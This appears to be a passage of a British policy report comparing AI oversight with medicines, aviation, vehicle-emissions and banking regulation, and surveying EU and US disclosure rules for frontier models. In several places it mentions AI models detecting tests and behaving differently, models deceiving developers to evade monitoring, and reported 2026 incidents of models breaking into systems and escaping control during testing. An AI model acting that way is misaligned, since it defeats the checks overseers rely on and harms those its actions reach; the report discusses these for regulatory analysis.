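Parliament could give a regulator the power to refuse approval, and the government already employs people at AISI who could advise that regulator. But passing a law would not create a reliable test for every kind of failure.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued that medicines regulation was a useful example for AI in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They compared general-purpose models with the riskiest medical devices, which can also be new, complex and capable of serious harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns about those devices because their makers have to prove that they are safe. A similar rule for AI would require developers, which already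 have the models and the test records, to produce the evidence.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that approval is a poor fit when it is hard to define the product or know what harm it might cause, and when several companies share responsibility for it. All of these problems apply to a model that one company builds, another adapts and a third connects to its customer records. But they thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of them.

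A legal demand for evidence might push AI developers to improve their tests, as it did with drug companies. When the US Congress began in 1962 to require proof that drugs worked, many had reached the market without well-controlled trials. Companies then had to run such trials to get approval, and the trials became normal. But AI researchers have a problem that medical researchers never had to solve, because an AI model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested.

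Safety cases may suit AI better than a fixed set of tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that safety cases could be useful to both developers and governments. A developer can add new kinds of evidence as testing improves, without waiting for a change in the law. The Nimrod inquiry shows the danger of this freedom, since a company that chooses its own evidence can also choose an argument that supports the conclusion it wants.

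The comparison is most convincing for a few severe dangers. For example, the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is clear, AISI already has relevant tests, and the main thing missing is a regulator that can refuse approval. The comparison is much less convincing for bias or bad advice across every possible use. Approving a general-purpose model for every use would be like approving a drug for every disease, whereas the MHRA approves a drug only for the conditions and patients that the evidence covers.

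## How do aviation, vehicle and financial regulators get evidence from firms that test themselves?

Aircraft makers, carmakers and banks carry out most of the tests that their regulators rely on, as AI developers do now. Regulators accept this because the companies have the product, the equipment and the specialists. Because a company might test badly or hide a bad result, regulators also check some of the work, punish companies that withhold information and collect reports once the product is in use.

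### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until a regulator has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. In Britain this is the job of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The process has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer describes its design, and the regulator decides which safety rules apply.
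2. They agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, for example with calculations, laboratory tests or test flights.
3. The manufacturer does the work, and the regulator reviews as much of it as it thinks necessary.
4. The regulator issues the certificate, and the manufacturer must get approval for any significant change to the design.

The second step makes it harder for a company to run many tests and show the regulator only the best results. An AI developer decides alone which tests to run and which results to show.

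A modern airliner needs thousands of separate checks, far more than a regulator's staff can do. The FAA therefore lets some Boeing employees, whom Boeing pays and manages, approve parts of a design on its behalf. The CAA similarly approves a manufacturer's design department and then accepts some of its work without checking it again. The people closest to a design are often the best at finding its faults, but they work for the company that wants it approved.

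### What Boeing did not tell regulators and pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX updated an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its engines were larger and further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development.

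| | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| What switched it on | A high nose angle and a strong turning force together | A high nose angle alone |
| When it could act | At high speed | At low speed as well |
| How far it could move the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The final version of MCAS took the nose angle from a single sensor and could act repeatedly. If that sensor failed, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The FAA approved the first MAX model on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

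The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and a later criminal case showed how much Boeing had kept to itself:

- **The software's existence.** Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.
- **Its greater power.** The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed believed that MCAS worked only at high speed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them, although a jury later acquitted one of the two.
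- **A bad test result.** In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- **A broken warning.** Boeing learned in 2017 that a light meant to tell pilots that their angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It told the FAA only after the first crash.

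Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX.

The simulator result is the most relevant to AI because Boeing had run the test and learned something important from it, so a law that only required testing would have made no difference. The committee's staff found that four of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency.

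The FAA was also at fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). It also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on its employees who did checks for the FAA. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the panel concluded that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. Different FAA teams had received different information about MCAS, and few people understood the whole system.

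Even good information did not guarantee that the regulator would act. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but its main criticisms agree with those of the international panel. The report listed five causes of the failure, including a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and the company's influence over the FAA's oversight, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

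### What changed after the crashes

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The review by the FAA (2021) lists the dependence on one sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and act only once each time the nose rises too far. Pilots now have to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

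In December 2020 Congress also changed the certification law. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to do its checks, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.

These changes did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel set up under the new law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder, but not impossible, for managers to retaliate against these employees.

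### Why pilots and engineers report near misses

Aviation regulators get evidence from pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others, as well as from manufacturers. British rules require these people to report events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. They normally have 72 hours to report to their employer or the CAA. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the CAA. An employer that finds a real safety risk must send the CAA its first findings within 30 days.

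People are less likely to report their own mistakes if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The rules therefore protect staff from punishment for honest errors they report, but not for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. This principle is called "just culture". Staff who don't trust their employer can also use a confidential scheme run by an independent charity, CHIRP.

The Lion Air case shows how much one report can matter. The night before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail. They landed safely and recorded some of the problems, but Indonesian investigators found that they had left out the most important details, including how they regained control. The next crew took off the following morning without that information.

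British whistleblowing law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, but it does not require an engineer at an AI company to report that an agent has deleted the wrong files. The reporting rules planned under the cyber security bill could require some companies to report such incidents. Those companies may receive fewer warnings than they expect if the people who report are not protected.

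### How Volkswagen beat the emissions test

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. It presents an example of the car to an approval authority, which in Britain is the Vehicle Certification Agency. The agency or an approved laboratory tests the car or watches the carmaker test it. The carmaker then certifies that every other car it makes of that model matches the approved type.

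European regulators used to measure a car's exhaust only in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance and could design cars to do well on it.

Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was being tested. American regulators found that it used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road, where the car produced far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

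Independent researchers uncovered the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. When American regulators questioned Volkswagen, it blamed technical faults for more than a year. They got a confession in September 2015 by saying that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

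Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles contained the software. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

In 2016, the British government tested diesel cars from manufacturers other than Volkswagen. It found no other company using Volkswagen's software, but the cars polluted far more on the road than the laboratory limits allowed.

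| European standard | Laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides | Average on the road | Road result compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 mg/km | 1,135 mg/km | 6.3 times |
| Euro 6 | 80 mg/km | 500 mg/km | 6.3 times |

The laboratory results were therefore misleading even when nobody had cheated. For example, a manufacturer could design its pollution controls to work best at the test temperatures and weaken them in colder weather, arguing that this protected the engine.

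From September 2017, new types of car also had to pass a test on public roads, with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg/km for a Euro 6 diesel, which was about a third of what the government had measured in 2016. Traffic, hills and weather make each drive different, so a car's software cannot easily detect the test. AI testers have a similar reason to use realistic tasks, since some models can detect tests.

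Regulators can also test cars that people already own, to check whether the pollution controls still work after years of driving. In April 2026 the government proposed adopting the newer Euro 7 standard and asked whether to change manufacturers' duties to test cars in use. Of the 15 vehicle manufacturers that replied, 12 supported Euro 7 for cars and vans, according to the Department for Transport's *Updating the minimum emission standard for new road vehicles* (2026).

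### When does designing for a test become cheating?

In July 2026 the High Court in London had to decide which diesel systems broke the old emissions rules. About 1.6 million people had made claims against carmakers, and the court examined 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. The rules banned "defeat devices", but the claimants and carmakers disagreed about what counted as one.

The judge, Lady Justice Cockerill, defined a defeat device narrowly. It had to detect the official test and be intended to make the pollution controls work better during the test than on the road, as Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026) explains. She found prohibited devices in three of the sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot or Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing the claimants. But she was not persuaded that the Mercedes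 device affected emissions.

The carmakers had argued that there may be good reasons for pollution controls to work differently in some conditions, and that their cases were unlike Volkswagen's. The claimants' lawyers said courts elsewhere in Europe had interpreted the law more broadly, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports that the lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

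A similar ban in an AI law would cover a developer that programmed its model to behave well only during tests, but it might not cover one that trained its model on tasks so similar to the official tests that the model scored well on them and badly elsewhere. A regulator would find both problems by testing the model in a different way, without having to prove what the developer intended.

### How the Automated Vehicles Act punishes silence

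Parliament wrote much stronger disclosure rules for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It can limit an authorisation to certain places and conditions, such as motorways.

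Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it safe, called the authorised self-driving entity. The government can demand information from that company, question its staff and suspend the authorisation. The Act also creates several offences:

- **Giving false information.** A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information that is relevant to safety.
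- **Withholding information.** It commits an offence if it fails to provide safety information that the rules or a formal notice require.
- **Destroying or hiding information.** Anyone who does this to stop the government from receiving accurate information that the rules or a notice require also commits an offence.

The maximum penalty for each is five years in prison, a fine or both. It rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. Suppose a company's tests show that its cars often fail to detect pedestrians in low sun, and it leaves this out of a required report. The higher penalty could apply if one of its cars then kills a pedestrian in low sun, but not if the car kills someone because its brakes fail.

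The offences cover companies that are still applying for authorisation, so a company could commit one before its car carries passengers. Regulations can require a company to name a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agrees to the offence is also guilty. These rules would make it harder for a company to blame a missing test result on confusion between departments.

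The offence of withholding information applies only to information that the company has a duty to provide. If the regulations don't require the results of failed simulator tests and nobody sends a notice asking for them, a company could keep them to itself. But it would commit an offence if leaving them out made the information it did provide misleading.

### Which parts of the Act are in force?

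Most of the Act, including the authorisation scheme and these offences, was not yet in force in December 2026. Ministers have been bringing it into force in stages.

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| General provisions (Part 7) | In force since May 2024 |
| Rules extending vehicle tampering and parts offences to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for self-driving taxis and buses (most of Part 5) | In force since 15 May 2026 |
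| Restrictions on advertising a car as "self-driving" | Due on 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation and the offences on safety information (Part 1) | Expected in late 2027 |

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the dates for the permits and advertising rules, and the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives the expected date for the rest of the Act. The safety principles were still a draft in the summer of 2026, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved them.

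In the meantime, companies can apply to run driverless vehicles under the pilot scheme. They must submit a safety case, and officials can ask for a demonstration. Once the vehicles are on the road, the company must report any safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send another report within 30 days. The government sets these duties as conditions of the order permitting the vehicles.

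Companies have been slow to use the new route. Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but with a licensed driver in every car. By then, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

Local politicians want more evidence before those drivers leave. Operators base their safety claims on studies in American cities, and the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that the results would apply to London's streets (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). The committee wants Transport for London, which must consent to any driverless passenger service in the city, to require clear plans for sharing data.

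### What banks have to tell regulators without being asked

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have a broader duty of openness than carmakers. Under the FCA's Principle 11, a firm must tell the FCA anything about itself that the FCA would reasonably expect to know. The PRA has almost the same rule. Senior managers have a similar personal duty, so a regulator can take action against them as well as the firm.

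The duty applies whether or not the regulator asks for the information. For example, a bank that discovers its AI system has wrongly rejected thousands of loan applications should tell the FCA, even if no rule mentions AI and the FCA has never asked about the system. The ICO could not rely on a comparable duty when the Home Office found bias in its facial recognition software.

Regulators have fined firms for breaching this duty. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor fined Goldman Sachs's London business £17.5 million for not telling it that American authorities were investigating the bank and one of its London staff. The regulator accepted that Goldman had not set out to hide anything but said its internal systems had failed. In 2013 it fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million, partly because Prudential had not told it about a plan to buy the Asian insurer AIA. The regulator learned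 of the plan only after a leak to the press.

"Reasonably expect" is a vague standard, but financial firms can interpret it using years of guidance and past cases. The FCA's rulebook, for example, requires immediate notice of anything that could seriously damage a firm's reputation or its ability to serve customers. An AI developer under a similar duty would need examples too, such as whether the regulator expected to hear about one strange test result or only a pattern. If the rule were too vague, a cautious company might report everything, making the serious cases hard to find among the trivial ones.

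The duty does not reach a bank's AI supplier, so the bank cannot report a fault that the supplier has kept to itself.

### How stress tests make banks' answers comparable

Regulators also have banks test themselves. In a stress test, the Bank of England describes an imaginary crisis and asks the largest banks to calculate how much they would lose. The banks use their own data and models because they know their loans best. The Bank then compares their answers, checks them against its own models and can adjust results that look too optimistic.

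The 2025 test covered seven large banks and building societies. Its hypothetical crisis included a 5% fall in the UK economy, 8.5% unemployment and a 28% fall in house prices. In this scenario, the lenders' main measure of financial strength, their best-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, fell from 14.5% to 11.0% overall. All seven had enough capital to keep lending.

Every bank faces the same scenario, so the Bank can spot unusual estimates. If six banks expect to lose 4% of their mortgage loans and a seventh with similar customers expects to lose 1%, the Bank knows to question the seventh. AI developers' safety results are harder to compare because each developer mostly uses its own tests.

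A stress test reveals only the weaknesses its designers think to test for. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a Europe-wide test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue three months later. The test had checked whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran short of funding.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. In such a test, the regulators could ask every large bank what it would do if the developer of a widely used model had to withdraw it for three days. Each bank might have a sensible plan to switch to another model. But only a regulator that saw all the plans would notice if most of them relied on the same replacement, whose developer might not be able to serve all the banks at once.

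The FCA already has a smaller programme called AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with its support. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and a second was due to start in April 2026. The FCA can use the programme to learn how these systems behave with real customers. But firms volunteer, so the programme may attract those that are already careful.

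### What a duty to test AI would need

None of these regulators relies only on a duty to test. Suppose a British law required an AI developer to test its agent before release, and the tests showed that the agent deleted the wrong files in one in every 2,000 tasks. What the regulator learned would depend on what else the law required.

| The law requires | What the regulator would learn |
|---|---|
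| Testing only | Perhaps nothing, because the developer could keep the result private |
| Testing and openness about safety problems | The developer's figure of one in 2,000 |
| Independent checks as well | Whether the figure holds for tasks that the developer did not choose |
| Reports from use as well | How often the agent deletes customers' files, and other failures that nobody tested for |

Reports made after release could reveal a problem that the developer and independent testers missed, but only if someone noticed it. A pilot knows when an aircraft dives, and a customer will probably notice missing files. But a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never find out why, so a regulator would also need employers to check their hiring results for each group of applicants.

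For each of these duties, the regulator also needs someone it can hold responsible. A bank can lose its British licence, and the Automated Vehicles Act allows the government to make a company name the person responsible for its safety information. A frontier developer has no such licence and may have no senior staff in Britain. A duty of openness would therefore work better if the developer had to name someone subject to British courts before releasing its model.

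## Do EU and US rules give Britain the information anyway?

British businesses mostly use frontier models from American companies, which also sell in the European Union and must obey its laws and those of some US states. These laws require developers to write down, publish or hand over much more than British law does. But the most detailed documents go confidentially to the EU's AI Office, usually no earlier than release day, and no British regulator has a right to see the AI Office's copies.

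### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every developer must document its model, give certain information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content.

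The Act has stricter rules for the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale ("systemic risk"). It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model from theft and cyber-attacks.

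The Act does not explain in detail how to do these things, but Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues do in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can sign the Code to show how it complies with the Act, or show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

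The Code sets a timetable for each company that signs.

| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before release | Finish a safety framework, which explains how it tests models and how much risk it will accept, and send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, normally with help from independent evaluators |
| By release | Send the AI Office a Model Report |
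| Every six months | Update the report for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

The Model Report would give a regulator much of the information it should seek about unpredictable behaviour. It must include all test results that help to explain the systemic risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. A regulator could use the samples to check what the company counted as a failure. The report must also include the system prompt, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

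Companies can skip outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Otherwise they must give evaluators enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, and may not have all of it by then. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can first send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, then send the test results by 22 March, by which time customers could have been using the model for three weeks. The developer must tell the Commission much earlier that a model will cross the training threshold, so the AI Office may know that a model is coming without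 knowing how it did in tests.

The public sees much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Even the AI Office may receive a redacted report if a national security law requires redactions, so an American law could limit what it learns about an American model.

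### How quickly companies must report incidents to the EU

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report of a serious incident depends on the harm.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline after the company learns of its model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

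Anthropic found its first three break-ins on 24 July 2026 and published them on 30 July. If the five-day deadline applied, the AI Office should have heard by 29 July, only a day before everyone else. But the report would have had to cover the chain of events and the harm, and a later report would have had to cover the causes. The deadline would not have helped in the months before Anthropic noticed the break-ins, because it starts when the company finds out.

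The Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it does not have to report a breach that caused no serious harm.

A company doesn't have to report a near miss separately, but it must update its Model Report if the near miss gives it good reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable.

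### What the Commission can force companies to hand over

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could talk to companies about these duties but could not force them to answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, or more, and require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the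 company broke the law.

AISI has none of these powers, but it may have more people to do the testing. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, while only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission officials had already been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which follows a Euronews report. On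 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control, according to the panel's web page.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

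The companies cooperated with the Commission, but its AI Office still needed its legal powers to ask for the rest of the information. AISI also relies on what developers choose to share, so it may not get everything it needs through cooperation alone.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research.

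Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Some lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts the lab tests outside the Commission's authority. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

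The answer may depend on the model, because Anthropic's break-ins involved both models it has sold and one it used only internally. The exemption for work done before release is a weak defence for testing a model that customers already use. It is stronger for the internal model, although Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they never release. The exception for real-world testing may not settle the matter, because it is meant for planned trials, not a test that reached the internet by mistake.

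OpenAI told the EU AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had a duty to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

The outcome matters in Britain because a developer's internal tests can reveal problems months before anyone else could notice them. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the EU might have no power to demand some records of these tests, and Britain could not then get them from Brussels under any agreement. Companies that signed the Code have promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but they could argue that the law does not require this before release.

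### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

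- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, with summaries of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

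The duty to report on internal use is unusual because it can cover a model that the company never sells. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

SB 53 also bars developers from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. This gives British readers more reason to trust American system cards on those risks, although the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue.

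The law deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk that a model will reject thousands of suitable job applicants would not meet this definition.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the most relevant category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The summer's break-ins caused no known injuries, so the companies may not have had to report them to California. The EU Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

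SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The protection does not cover reports to British regulators, so an engineer in San Francisco who sent test results to the ICO could not rely on it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law. Large developers will have to publish documents similar to those California requires and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, although New York's general employment law protects some workers who report wrongdoing.

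Neither state law is certain to last in its present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Why outsiders rarely see American test results

The US government can see a model before the public documents appear, through a voluntary system that Trump ordered in June 2026 and that allows up to 30 days of testing. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

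The White House called participation voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse after the Commerce Department's export ban that month, which kept two Anthropic models off the market until 1 July. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the arrangement as licensing in practice. Sources cited in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) said the government also began deciding which organisations could use some models before their general release.

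No rule requires officials to publish what they find, and outsiders know little even about the testing procedure. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

A British regulator therefore can't tell from a model's release whether American officials tested it thoroughly, found a problem and had it fixed, or looked only at cyber-attacks. American officials have been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

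### Which documents could a UK regulator get?

The table sets out the main duties, along with the voluntary American tests.

| Duty | What the developer discloses | To whom | Before or after release? | Public or confidential? | Can a UK regulator obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Main sources of training content | Everyone | By release | Public | Yes |
| EU safety framework | How it tests models and judges risk | AI Office | Finished at least two weeks before, then sent within five business days | Confidential, sometimes with a public summary | Summary yes; full version only from the developer or by agreement |
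| EU Model Report | Test results, samples and reasons for release | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days after | Confidential, sometimes with a public summary | Summary yes; full version only from the developer or by agreement |
| EU incident report | Causes, harm and response | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Mostly after | Confidential | Only from the developer or by agreement |
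| California framework | How it manages catastrophic risks | Everyone | Before, with yearly reviews | Public, with some redactions | Yes |
| California transparency report | Summary of risk assessments | Everyone | By release | Public, with some redactions | Yes |
| California internal-use summary | Catastrophic risks from models the developer uses itself | Office of Emergency Services | Either | Confidential | Only from the developer |
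| California incident report | What happened and when | Office of Emergency Services | Either | Confidential, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Only from the developer |
| New York framework and transparency report, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Everyone | By release | Public, with some redactions | Yes |
| New York incident report, from 2027 | What happened and when | New office in the financial regulator | Either | Confidential | Only from the developer |
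| US government testing (voluntary) | Access to the model | US officials | Up to 30 days before | Confidential | No known route, although AISI may learn some results |

EU confidentiality rules don't stop a developer from giving Britain a copy of its Model Report, since they restrict what the Commission does with it. The ICO could demand the relevant parts if it needed them to oversee the use of personal data. Ofcom might do the same for online safety, since under the Code, developers are meant to consider risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The Code also makes the report easier to request, because it sets out the document's name, what it should contain and when it should be finished.

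### Agreements to share information

The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary and under an agreement that protects it (Article 78(5), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*). No agreement giving a British body access to Model Reports is publicly known. The provision also covers only "regulatory authorities", which may exclude AISI because it is not one. The ICO or the FCA would fit better, but neither has AISI's experience of testing frontier models.

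Financial regulators have a narrower arrangement. In January 2026 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA agreed with their EU counterparts to cooperate in overseeing technology companies that are critical to the financial system. This could help if both sides designated the same AI developer, but regulators would mainly learn whether the developer's services were reliable.

AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to share information about models and test them together. Britain and the US agreed to cooperate more under a wider technology deal in September 2025, but the US suspended it that December. Neither agreement was legally binding, and AISI still lost early access to some American models in September 2026.

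AISI also belongs to an international network of government AI testing bodies, which includes the European Commission. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. This may help AISI design better tests, but membership does not entitle it to developers' confidential reports.

The ICO signed a declaration of cooperation with California's privacy regulator in 2025, but companies send their AI incident reports to a different office, the state's Office of Emergency Services. Several experts who advise the Commission work at British universities, including its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. They cannot informally pass confidential information to UK regulators, because members of the scientific panel sign declarations of confidentiality and the Commission's staff have similar duties.

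### How much of the gap foreign law fills

Foreign law is most useful to British officials who want to know, after release, how a large developer assessed the risk of a catastrophe. They can read the California report and any EU summary, and they have more reason to trust these than a purely voluntary document. But they cannot check the developer's conclusions without the full test results.

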